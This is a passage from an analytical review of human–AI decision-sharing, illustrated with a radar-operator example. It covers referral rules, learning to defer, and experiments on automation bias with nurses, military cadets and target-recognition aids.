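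Task graphs are now common in systems built from language models. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) reviews systems in which the nodes are subtasks and the lines between them represent order, data or logical relations. Some of these systems revise the graph as results come in. In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), an agent can ask to split a task it finds too large, and a controller checks the request before adding the new subtasks. By contrast, Vignati and colleagues' drones chose among alternatives that a designer had drawn in advance. A graph that grows can handle work that nobody foresaw, but an operator would find the graph harder to predict, and error rates that the designer had calculated might no longer apply.

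*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) measures how much agents actually depended on each other. It counts an interdependence whenever the effects of one agent's action meet a condition that another agent's later action requires. This resembles a binding, but researchers find it in a record of what happened. They count it as constructive only if it contributes to the goal and does not simply loop. A radar crew's designer could use a similar count to check whether anyone was using the bindings in the graph.

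### Coordination as work

A joint activity graph shows what the operator and the program exchange, but not how much effort the exchange takes. In *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, IJtsma and Hargis (2026) criticize coactive design as a whole for the same omission. Their alternative, the Joint Strategy Analysis Toolkit, is for use early in a project, before anyone has built the machine.

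Each node in the toolkit's graph is either a function, which is a piece of work, or a resource, which is something that functions use or produce, including information. Lines run only between functions and resources, so two functions are connected only if they share a resource. At the radar station, fusing the data would produce a track, and every function that used the track would be connected to it. In a joint activity graph, a binding can link only activities under the same parent, or a parent with its own children, so information for a distant branch has to travel up the hierarchy and down again. The toolkit's graph has no such restriction, which makes it easier to trace everything a change to the track would affect.

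IJtsma and Hargis also include functions and resources for coordination. Monitoring a robot, predicting its next move and redirecting it are all functions. The operator's awareness of what the robot is doing is a resource that monitoring produces. With these in the graph, a designer who gives the robot more independence can see what new work this creates for the operator.

IJtsma and Hargis use the example of a ground robot that drives through debris at a damaged nuclear plant with help from a remote operator. The two could share three functions: planning the path, locating obstacles and working out the robot's position. IJtsma and Hargis scored each division of these functions by its modularity. Modularity is high when each party's functions connect mainly with one another and low when they depend heavily on the other party's functions. The team could reach the best available score, 0.082,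 by giving the operator all three functions. The worst score was −0.163, with the operator planning the path and the robot doing the other two. Someone working from Fitts's list might well have chosen that division, since it leaves planning to the person and measurement to the machine.

They then simulated the drive 135 times, varying how far ahead the robot and operator could see and the age limit for the planned path. For example, if the limit was 20 seconds and the path was 25 seconds old, the simulation had to update the path and any other outdated information before choosing the next place to drive to. When the limit was too long for how far they could see, the robot drove into unsafe areas. Seeing further ahead let the operator and robot exchange information less often while still avoiding those areas.

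A radar crew has a similar problem with old tracks. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second covers five kilometres in 20 seconds, so an operator who spends that long on a second opinion may be judging a position well out of date. The toolkit could help a designer estimate how often the screen would have to refresh and how much checking the operator would then have to do.

The simulated operator and robot acted instantly and never made mistakes. IJtsma and Hargis designed them this way, reasoning that a strategy that is difficult for perfect agents will certainly be difficult for real ones. However, a schedule that works in the simulation could still overwhelm a person. The researchers have applied the toolkit only to this case and have not yet tested whether designers who use it produce better systems.

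## Third view: use measured performance to decide who handles each case

A designer who has drawn a table or a graph for the radar screen still has to decide which of its thirty aircraft the operator should look at. Fixed function allocation gives the same answer for every aircraft. Coactive design gives the operator and the program ways to help each other, but the designer still has to judge when that help is worth the operator's time. In the third view, if the designer knows how often the operator and the program are wrong, software can calculate whose label is likely to do less harm for each aircraft.

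The argument for routing cases by measured performance is strong. An operator adds a lot by checking an aircraft that the program can only guess at, but little by checking one that it can classify almost perfectly. Under a fixed role, the operator handles both the same way. Routing also requires only two error rates, not a theory of how the operator thinks, and anyone can test whether it works by adding up the penalties. If programmers improve the classifier, the same rule sends the operator different aircraft, so nobody has to redefine the roles.

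### The referral rule

Kaza and colleagues derive the rule from expected costs. Suppose that the program has examined an aircraft and puts the probability that it is hostile at *p*. A miss costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*. The program will choose whichever label has the lower expected cost. It cannot know in advance what the operator would say, so it predicts this from the operator's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). The two expected costs are:

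- **Program:** the smaller of *p* × *M* and (1 − *p*) × *F*
- **Operator:** *p* × (1 − TPR) × *M* + (1 − *p*) × FPR × *F*

A designer can add a charge for the operator's time to the second line. The referral index is the program's cost minus the operator's cost, which is the expected saving from referring that aircraft to the operator.

The operator's two rates get worse as the number of referrals grows, so the index depends on the load. Suppose that both mistakes cost 1, and that the operator has rates of 85% and 6% under a light load and 75% and 12% under a heavy one. The expected costs are then:

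| | Program decides | Operator decides, light load | Operator decides, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.105 | 0.185 |
| *p* = 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0.133 |

At *p* = 0.5 the program's decision is no better than a coin toss, and referral is worthwhile under either load. At *p* = 0.1 referral saves 0.031 under the light load but loses 0.033 under the heavy one, so a busy operator should not see this aircraft. By the same formulas, referral is worthwhile for any *p* between about 0.07 and 0.86 under the light load, and between about 0.14 and 0.78 under the heavy one.

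The software still has to choose how many aircraft to refer. Kaza and colleagues prove that, for any given number, it should refer the aircraft with the largest indices. The total cost is the cost of letting the program label everything, minus the sum of the referred aircraft's indices, and the first amount doesn't depend on which aircraft are referred. The software repeats the calculation for every number it is allowed to refer and chooses the one with the lowest total cost.

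This last step matters because each extra referral makes the operator less accurate on all the others. For example, a batch might contain six aircraft at *p* = 0.5 and six at *p* = 0.2, with six referrals making a light load and twelve a heavy one. Referring only the first six saves 6 × 0.395 = 2.37. Referring all twelve saves only 6 × 0.315 + 6 × 0.054 = 2.21, because the operator does worse on the first six, which need attention most. Checking the index alone would miss this, since it is still positive (0.054) for each aircraft at 0.2 under the heavy load.

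### Two experiments at the radar screen

Kaza and colleagues tested the rule with volunteers on their simulated radar display. They first had to measure how accuracy changes with load. They recruited 28 people and kept the data from the 18 who completed at least 55% of their tasks. After three practice rounds, each person worked through 24 two-minute rounds of 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects and could rest between rounds. When time ran out, the software labelled the remaining objects at random.

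The measured rates came within 0.1 of those predicted by a simple model. In the model, a volunteer needs 12 seconds per object, labels up to ten objects with the decision tree, and labels the rest at random. With 15 objects, this gives a true positive rate of about 75% and a false positive rate of about 20%. The model assumes that time pressure keeps operators from finishing but does not worsen their judgment. A designer could therefore reduce the effect of load by keeping the program's label when the operator runs out of time. At the program's average error rates, the figures for 15 objects would improve to about 85% and 9%, but the real gain would be smaller because the program refers the objects on which it is least reliable. Excluding ten of the 28 volunteers for finishing too little probably makes the measured operators look faster than those at a radar station would be.

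The second experiment compared two ways of choosing referrals. Fifteen new volunteers took part, and 14 produced usable data. The researchers generated 12 batches of 30 objects and divided each batch twice, once under each policy. The "blind" policy used both parties' error rates to set the number of referrals, seven per batch, and then picked the objects at random. The optimal policy used each object's referral index and rarely referred more than nine objects from a batch. Every volunteer worked through both versions of all 12 batches in random order, without knowing the penalties, which were again 12 for a miss and 8 for a false alarm.

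The optimal policy led to lower total penalties, and a difference this consistent would almost never arise by chance (*t* = 25.6, *p* ≈ 10⁻¹²). The difference held in a second test that also accounted for how much each volunteer's results varied (*t* = 4.99, *p* = 0.0002).

But random selection is a weak baseline. A sensible engineer without the formula would probably refer the aircraft closest to the decision threshold, and the experiment does not show how much better the index is than that. The paper's computer simulations, which used imaginary operators, help a little because they included a third policy that used the data but always referred the same number of tasks. In all 25 settings, the optimal policy's cost was at least 15% lower than the blind policy's, and the constant-number policy did almost as well as the optimal one. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right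 aircraft to refer, and very little from varying the number.

### Learning when to defer

Kaza and colleagues' rule assumes that, under a given load, the operator is equally good at recognizing every hostile aircraft. A real operator may be excellent with fast jets but poor with drones. Learning to defer is a machine-learning method that learns such differences from examples. Engineers collect cases for which they have both the correct answer and an expert's answer. They use these to train a classifier, which labels cases, and a rejector, which selects the cases to pass to the expert. In one common version, "defer" is an extra label, and training raises that label's score on cases the expert got right.

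*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives a rule that the rejector is meant to approximate, which is to defer when the expert's probability of being right is at least as high as the probability of the classifier's most likely label. With two labels and equal costs, this is the same as the referral rule. At *p* = 0.1, the program is right 90% of the time if it says "non-hostile", while the operator is right 93.1% of the time under the light load and 86.7% under the heavy one.

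Researchers usually test these systems on simulated experts. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used real readings by radiologists, which they believe nobody had done before with medical images. Their main dataset has 324 chest X-rays, which up to ten radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, the radiologists alone 91.9%, and the radiologists with assistance 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer also scored 92.0%. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the system could decide the case itself, pass the image to an unaided radiologist, or pass it to a radiologist with the AI's suggestions. It sent 38% of cases to a person.

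That is a big improvement, but two details make it weaker evidence for case-by-case routing. The dataset was too small to model each radiologist, so the researchers pooled their answers into one composite reader, which is not available to any hospital. Also, a router given only the condition in question, and not the image, reached the same 97.5%. Such a router treats every question about fractures the same way, so it is a form of function allocation that assigns each condition by measured accuracy instead of Fitts's list.

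MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with 105,915 women, tested a related idea on a much larger scale. Software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read exams with low or intermediate scores, two read those with high scores, and all of them received the software's advice (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). In the comparison group, two radiologists read every exam. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that the software group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group, with 44.2% less reading work and no significant increase in false positives. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of exams in the software group needed only one reader.

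MASAI is good evidence that software can direct scarce human attention in a high-stakes job, but weaker evidence for learning to defer. A radiologist read every exam, so the software never decided alone, and it routed exams by its risk score rather than by any reader's measured accuracy. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the routing from that of the software's advice.

### Referral changes the operator

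The formulas assume that the operator's error rates depend only on the operator and the load. Critics can point out that the rates also depend on how a case reaches the operator.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. For one group, the AI held back predictions that were likely to do harm and displayed the message "the model defers to you" instead. Simulations of such systems usually assume that people then decide as they would with no AI, and the study tested that assumption. The clinicians' false positive rate did stay about the same (41%, against 40% with no AI), but they failed to give 42% of the treatments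 that patients needed, compared with 31% with no AI.

Everyone in that group had first confirmed they understood that a deferral was not a prediction that the patient was healthy. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have read it that way anyway, or that the predictions still on the screen drew their attention to other conditions. The increase was 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in their work and only 2 points among those who had. Experience may therefore help, but the study was too small to test this properly. If the radar operator's miss rate rose by the same 11 points, from 15% to 26%, the saving at *p* = 0.1 under a light load would shrink by about a third, from 0.031 to 0.020.

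Routing also changes the mix of cases that a person sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three routing methods on chest X-rays, only 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People recognized 72% of the smooth galaxies when these made up half of the set, but only 62% when they made up nine tenths of it. After a long run of identical answers, participants seemed to expect a different one, and they were more often wrong when they switched.

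The volunteers were untrained and received no feedback, so an air-defence operator might resist the urge better. Still, the radar program would produce the same kind of shift. It mainly refers aircraft with a *p* near 0.5 to the operator, so perhaps half of the aircraft the operator sees would be hostile, compared with 20 in 100 on the whole screen. Error rates measured in an exercise with the ordinary mix might not apply to the referred aircraft.

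Operators also tire. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% by late morning. Kaza and colleagues' volunteers rested between rounds to keep fatigue from affecting the results.

Supporters of routing can fairly reply that the operator should be measured under the conditions that routing creates. When Kaza and colleagues rechecked their volunteers' error rates on referred objects in the second experiment, the rates were similar to those in the first. Where error rates do change, the software can adjust, as Mou and colleagues' system does by taking into account whether the expert's recent answers were right. On chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each day, it raised the average AUROC (the chance of ranking a case with the condition above one without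 it) from 0.79 to about 0.84. The researchers had exaggerated the simulated fatigue to make differences easier to see. But when they replayed real answers from three people labelling everyday images, accuracy rose by 3.8 and 1.8 points for two of them, with too little data to be sure about the third.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for how each referral tires the person and can worsen their later decisions. The software may handle a fairly hard case itself so that the person is fresher for a harder one later. It outperformed older methods at every level of human involvement, but the people were all simulated, using fatigue curves that the researchers supplied.

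### Errors that are too rare to count

The rule requires the operator's miss rate, which can be measured only on hostile aircraft. To estimate a miss rate of 15% to within three percentage points, a designer needs the operator's labels on about 540 hostile aircraft at each load. If one aircraft in a thousand is hostile, the operator would have to label more than half a million aircraft at each load to encounter that many. Exercises can supply more hostile aircraft, but people search differently when targets are common. Pesenti and colleagues review studies, including some of airport security and breast screening, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare.

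Even MASAI had this problem. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared the two groups on interval cancers, those not detected at screening but found before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. With some 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93. The trial showed that the software's group was not meaningfully worse, but the 12% difference was not significant, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes. Few armed forces could run a trial that large on hostile aircraft.

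The evidence also comes only from cases that somebody checks. Mou and colleagues point out that their system gets feedback on the expert's accuracy only from deferred cases. If it stops deferring to a tired operator, it cannot detect that the operator has recovered. The program's confident mistakes are more dangerous. An aircraft wrongly given a *p* of 0.01 has a negative referral index, so the operator never sees it, and the formulas provide no way to detect the error.

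The usual remedy is to refer some cases purely to learn from them. A station could send the operator a small random sample of the aircraft that the program is sure about, and mix in test cases with known answers. This takes operator time and would still find rare errors slowly. A designer could also work out how bad the operator's rates would have to be before the routing changed. A rough estimate of those rates is good enough at *p* = 0.5, where referral is much better under both of the loads above, but not at *p* = 0.1.

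The router can also fail in ways that average accuracy doesn't show. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that one learned method mostly deferred positive images, whether or not the classifier was bad at them. Small changes to the threshold sometimes made the system defer everything. At a radar station, the operator would then have to handle thirty aircraft at once.

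### Sending information with the case

A referral index is one number per aircraft. The software can use it to decide who should handle the aircraft, but not to work out what the operator needs to know about that aircraft, which is the main concern of interdependence analysis and of research on handoffs.

The routing decision can also include what information to send with a case. In Sun and colleagues' study, the system chose between sending an image alone and sending it with suggestions, and the option to add suggestions accounted for the whole improvement on the real readings. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several experts and several sources of information, each with a price. For each expert, the software finds the source that gives the lowest expected error plus price, or sends no advice if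 that scores lower. It then compares the experts, each with their best option. The software can choose a weaker expert if cheap information would correct most of their mistakes.

For a radar operator, the sources might be the flight schedule, the program's estimate of *p* and the track's recent history, with the seconds spent reading them counted as a penalty. Training such a system on people would be hard. The method's experts are fixed functions that can answer the same case again with different advice, but an operator who has already judged an aircraft without the schedule will remember the case when the schedule appears.

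The program may also need information from the operator instead of a decision. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) studies language models that diagnose patients from incomplete evidence. The model can decide, ask for more information or hand the case to a clinician. If it could only decide or defer, it would have to hand over a case that one answer might have settled. At the radar screen, the program could ask the operator whether a flight has been diverted, then decide the case itself. The tests used invented patients. The paper counts a deferral only as a case without a decision, because there is no validated standard for when deferring is right.

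### Routing within a designed relationship

All of these systems choose from options that somebody has listed, and an interdependence analysis table is a good way to draw up the list. The table shows where routing makes sense. In the aircraft table, either the operator or the program can classify aircraft, so software can assign each case to one of them. Only the program can fuse the sensor data, so that row needs no routing. If a rule reserves the final label for the operator, the software can still choose which aircraft the operator should examine carefully first. In the schedule row, the operator knows about late changes, so the program might usefully ask about them.

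The referral index in turn adds to the table by putting a value on a second look, which the colours do not show. The designer would first decide what the operator sees with each referral, then measure the operator's error rates with that display, and then compute the routing. If the display changed, the designer would have to measure the error rates again.

*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) divides the work similarly. Designers prepare the machine to cooperate before it goes into use, and the system then adapts during the work, for instance when it detects a change in the operator's mental workload. Kaza and colleagues use the number of referrals as a stand-in for workload, which is reasonable for identical two-minute rounds but less so for an operator who is also on the phone. In a joint activity graph, the index could be part of the strategy the engine uses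 to choose which aircraft to send to the operator next.

The two approaches conflict over predictability, because the optimal policy may treat similar aircraft differently from one batch to the next. A designer could instead set a rule that the operator gets every aircraft with a *p* between 0.15 and 0.8, and use the formulas to calculate how many more mistakes to expect. In the earlier batch of twelve, all the aircraft fall within that range, so the operator would get all of them, and the expected number of mistakes avoided would drop from 2.37 to 2.21. The designer can then decide whether a rule the operator can remember is worth an extra 0.16 mistakes per batch.

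## Do people catch the machine's errors?

All three views depend on how well people judge a machine's output. A designer who gives the labelling to the program and a veto to the operator assumes the operator will notice wrong labels. Under coactive design, the operator should notice them if the display shows the right things. Routing saves as much as the formulas predict only if the operator is as accurate on the referred aircraft as in the tests.

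A human check makes a system safer only if the person tends to be right when the machine is wrong. In the earlier calculation, an operator who copied half of the program's labels lost much of the benefit of a second opinion.

The operator also has to leave correct labels alone. In 100 aircraft, 20 of them hostile, the newer program from that calculation makes about six mistakes and gets 94 labels right. An operator who catches half of the mistakes removes three. But if the operator overturns more than about 3% of the 94 correct labels, the pair makes more mistakes than the program alone. A better program leaves fewer mistakes to catch, so it takes even fewer wrong corrections to cancel out the operator's benefit.

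### Nurses with an early-warning tool

Two parties can have different strengths when researchers test them separately, and still make the same mistakes when they work together. Morey, Rayo and Woods found this in a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, which they describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient. They worked under four conditions:

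- with no AI help
- with an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- with both the prediction and the annotations

Participants were scored on how much more concerned they were about patients heading for an emergency than about the others. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. The loss can exceed 100% because the score is a difference. For example, if unaided participants rated their concern three points higher for the emergency patients, a 60% gain would widen that gap to 4.8 points, a 100% loss would close it, and a 120% loss would leave participants slightly more concerned about the other patients.

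The algorithm did poorly on some cases that the nurses found easy on their own, which is what a designer would want from a human check. But when the screen showed a misleading prediction, the nurses got those cases wrong too. Follow-up analyses by Morey, Rayo and Woods suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong. The researchers do not think the nurses were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the AI.

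Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore recommend joint activity testing, a procedure they have been developing since 2020. According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), testers must at minimum evaluate the people and the AI together and include cases on which the AI does well, moderately and badly. They then look at the results for each kind of case separately, because an average can hide rare but severe failures.

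For the radar screen, a tester would pick some aircraft that the program labels correctly with high confidence, some that it labels with low confidence, and some that it labels incorrectly with high confidence. Operators would label all of them with and without the program. The tester would then plot the operators' accuracy against the program's to see how steeply the operators' accuracy falls as the program's does.

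The nursing results show why the average is a poor guide. Taking the middle of each range, the tool helped by about 60% at its best and hurt by about 108% at its worst. If every case were one or the other, the nurses' average would fall below their unaided performance only if the tool was at its worst in more than about 36% of cases. A hospital could therefore adopt a tool that misled its nurses on one patient in five and still report an improvement.

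The study does not show how much harm such a tool would do on a real ward, which depends on how often it fails that badly. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and 12 nurses are too few to show whether qualified staff are better at resisting bad predictions. Joint activity tests are also slower and more expensive than testing an algorithm alone, and they need someone who knows the work well enough to choose the hard cases. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), most of the laboratory's earlier studies had only 20 to 30 participants.

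### Cadets identifying aircraft

Military officers might be better than nursing students at catching the machine's errors, since they train for decisions with serious consequences. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. In a task similar to the one at the radar screen, participants used the wing taper, wing tips and tail of a pictured aircraft to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

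After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant identified ten aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. Participants gave a first answer, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues described each adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was right.

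Horowitz and Kahn had run the same experiment in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries and reported it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). People with little knowledge or experience of AI were fairly unlikely to change their answers on its advice. Those with a moderate amount changed them more often, and those with the most changed them less often than the moderate group. As familiarity with AI increased, the modelled chance of switching rose from 19% to 29% and then fell to 22%. The 702 people in the later comparison were the members of this sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

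The main comparison uses the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled chance of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages look lower than the modelled ones because they have a different denominator. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The actual count of 516 is so close that it must include rounds with correct advice, where nobody could follow wrong advice. If half of the advice was wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 rounds (7.8%), and the public in 143 of about 796 (18%). These figures nearly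 match the modelled ones, which come only from rounds with wrong advice and are the better guide to how often bad advice changes someone's mind.

The same arithmetic makes the figures for rejecting correct advice doubtful. If cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, 229 rejections would mean that they turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only when a participant switched to it, so in many of the 229 cases the cadet had probably already given the right answer and kept it. They concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. The nearly equal figures for cadets and the public therefore show little about algorithm aversion in either group.

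The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is better supported, but it has several possible explanations. Overall, cadets changed their answers only about half as often as the public did, whoever was advising them. Since half of the advice was wrong, ignoring all of it would have done no harm on average and would have earned a perfect score for resisting bad advice. Ignoring advice would be a serious weakness with a program that was right 95% of the time.

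Cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the public. The public's score was close to what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, although five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have made the cadets more careful. But in their model, neither a participant's background in AI nor their attitude to it predicted who would follow wrong advice. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That would be sensible in an air force that tests its software, but in the experiment the tested advisers were no more accurate than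 the untested ones.

The two groups also answered at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognizing a wing shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and they doubt that the average person had learned enough about AI to behave differently. They may be right about the task, but people who have seen a chatbot make confident mistakes could well treat an algorithm's advice differently. Repeating the survey with the public would show whether the timing matters.

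The experiment leaves out omission errors. In the rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so Kahn and colleagues could not test whether people relax when a machine gives no advice. Omission errors may be more dangerous for the radar operator, because nothing prompts a second look at a hostile aircraft that the program has missed.

### False marks and missing marks

Experiments on aided target recognition come closer to testing this. The software highlights possible targets in a soldier's view, so it can fail by marking something harmless or by leaving a real target unmarked.

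Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues (2018) directly compared misses with false alarms in *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks*. They asked 140 students and online workers to click on every tank in still pictures of grassland while software marked tanks with icons. The software's only errors were misses (tanks with no icon) for one group and false alarms (icons over houses) for the other. The share of correct marks varied from 25% to 100%.

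The software's misses did no measurable harm. As it missed more tanks, participants searched for longer and found them without help. False alarms made participants perform worse than they did with no software, even when the software was fairly reliable. They clicked on houses and overlooked more real tanks, although every tank in their pictures had an icon. Participants in the false-alarm group were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those in the other group. They also spent less time on each picture as false alarms increased, which suggests they were giving up. Yet the two groups trusted the software about equally, so people may not notice how much false alarms affect them.

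It would be risky to conclude that radar operators can cope with a program that misses hostile aircraft. The participants had no time limit and could recognize a tank in an open field without an icon, whereas a hostile aircraft looks like any other dot until someone opens its data. Monfort and colleagues also expect that the pattern might reverse in harder searches. The result on false alarms is more worrying for the radar program, because nearly half of the cruder program's "hostile" labels are wrong.

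*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) describes a US Army experiment in which 40 soldiers stood guard in virtual reality and decided from a camouflage pattern whether an approaching soldier was a friend or an enemy. In some rounds, the software highlighted the approaching soldier and also, by mistake, about a third of the civilians nearby. The highlighting had no clear effect on how often participants confused friend and enemy. They mistook 31% of friendly soldiers for enemies but only 15% of enemies for friends.

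This is reassuring about clutter but shows little about whether people catch errors. The software never missed the approaching soldier, and its highlights never indicated which side anyone was on, so participants had no wrong label to catch. Gardony, Whitig and Okano later added threat assessments with an estimate of their uncertainty in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*. Participants seemed to rely on the assessments more when the target was far away. That makes sense if the software can make out distant targets better than they can, but distance also makes it harder for them to check whether a label is right.

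An Australian experiment did include wrong labels. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed officer cadets short video clips of a person approaching a friendly soldier. The cadets had to shoot if the person was armed and hold fire otherwise. Each clip had a correct label, a wrong label or no label. The first round had 54 cadets and clear footage. The second round had 27 different cadets, and the researchers blurred the footage to make the labels more useful.

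The labels had no significant effect in either round, so wrong labels did not noticeably mislead the cadets. Cadets made the right decision 77.6% of the time with clear footage and 69.4% with blurred footage, and they were usually confident even when they were wrong. Many of the mistakes involved an oddly shaped camera. According to the researchers' model, when clear footage had a wrong label and showed a person in military clothing, cadets would decide correctly about 94% of the time if the person held a rifle, but only 32% if the person held the camera. Correct labels did not noticeably reduce such mistakes.

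Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake. They also had about 20 seconds and little else to do, so they could rely on their own eyes, which a radar operator with fifty aircraft cannot do. With only 27 cadets in the blurred round, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### What the averages show

The best-known summary of such experiments, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), is now mostly of historical interest. It combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 and measured differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*). People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the pair did better than either alone when the person was stronger (+0.46), and worse than the AI alone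 when the AI was stronger (−0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss was concentrated in decision tasks, and that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

The same researchers have since built a version that updates itself, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which uses AI agents to find and read the papers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. The pattern was similar, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the person or the AI alone. Almost none of these studies were in the earlier analysis, so the pattern evidently doesn't depend on one generation of software.

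When a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person is adding more mistakes than they remove. This fits the calculation at the start of the section, in which an operator checking a good program can do harm by overturning only a few correct labels. Checking may still be worthwhile, because an average treats a slightly worse essay and a missed emergency as the same kind of loss, and a designer may accept a few more ordinary mistakes in exchange for fewer disasters. The comparison is also a little harsh on the pair, which has to beat whichever party scored higher in the experiment, and that party may have been partly lucky.

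Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's performance on its own, so the second figure is much less certain than the first. Vaccaro and colleagues also left out rule-based decision aids and simple classifiers, which would exclude the radar program.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Supporters of function allocation could cite this result, and so could supporters of coactive design, who also divide work into subtasks before deciding who helps with each. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and they treat the finding as a hypothesis to test.

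### Training, explanations and deciding first

Training is the most common remedy. The West Point results are encouraging, but people were not randomly assigned to become cadets, so we cannot tell whether training made the difference. Morey, Rayo and Woods report that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. A general warning is probably not enough either, since Skitka's students followed wrong instructions after she told them the aid was fallible.

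Training might be more useful if it showed people when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and did not show participants the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback. Human–AI pairs in those conditions tended to do slightly better than the stronger party alone (*g* = 0.12), while pairs without feedback tended to do worse (−0.17), but neither figure is clearly different from zero.

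Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also gave explanations. With explanations but no feedback, human-AI pairs did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both, they tended to do better (0.30), but this estimate comes from only 24 results, and the true effect could be zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do.

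Feedback is also hard to give during real operations. A radar operator may never learn whether a distant aircraft was hostile, and a wrong label that caused no trouble looks the same as a right one. An air force would have to give operators the correct answers in exercises, ideally with aircraft that the program is known to mislabel.

Coactive design strongly suggests another remedy, showing people the underlying data. The nurses had each patient's vital signs and laboratory results in every condition, but this did not protect them from bad predictions. Adding annotations that highlighted data made little difference, even when the data did not support the prediction. According to Ohio State University, Rayo thought the prediction itself, a solid red bar, had overwhelmed everything else on the screen. For the radar program, putting the label in smaller type might help more than adding another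 panel of data.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which seems to contradict the nursing study. Explanations may make people more willing to follow the AI. That raises average performance when the AI is usually right, but it doesn't help people notice when the AI is wrong. A designer who wants the operator to catch errors should therefore measure performance separately on cases the AI labels wrongly.

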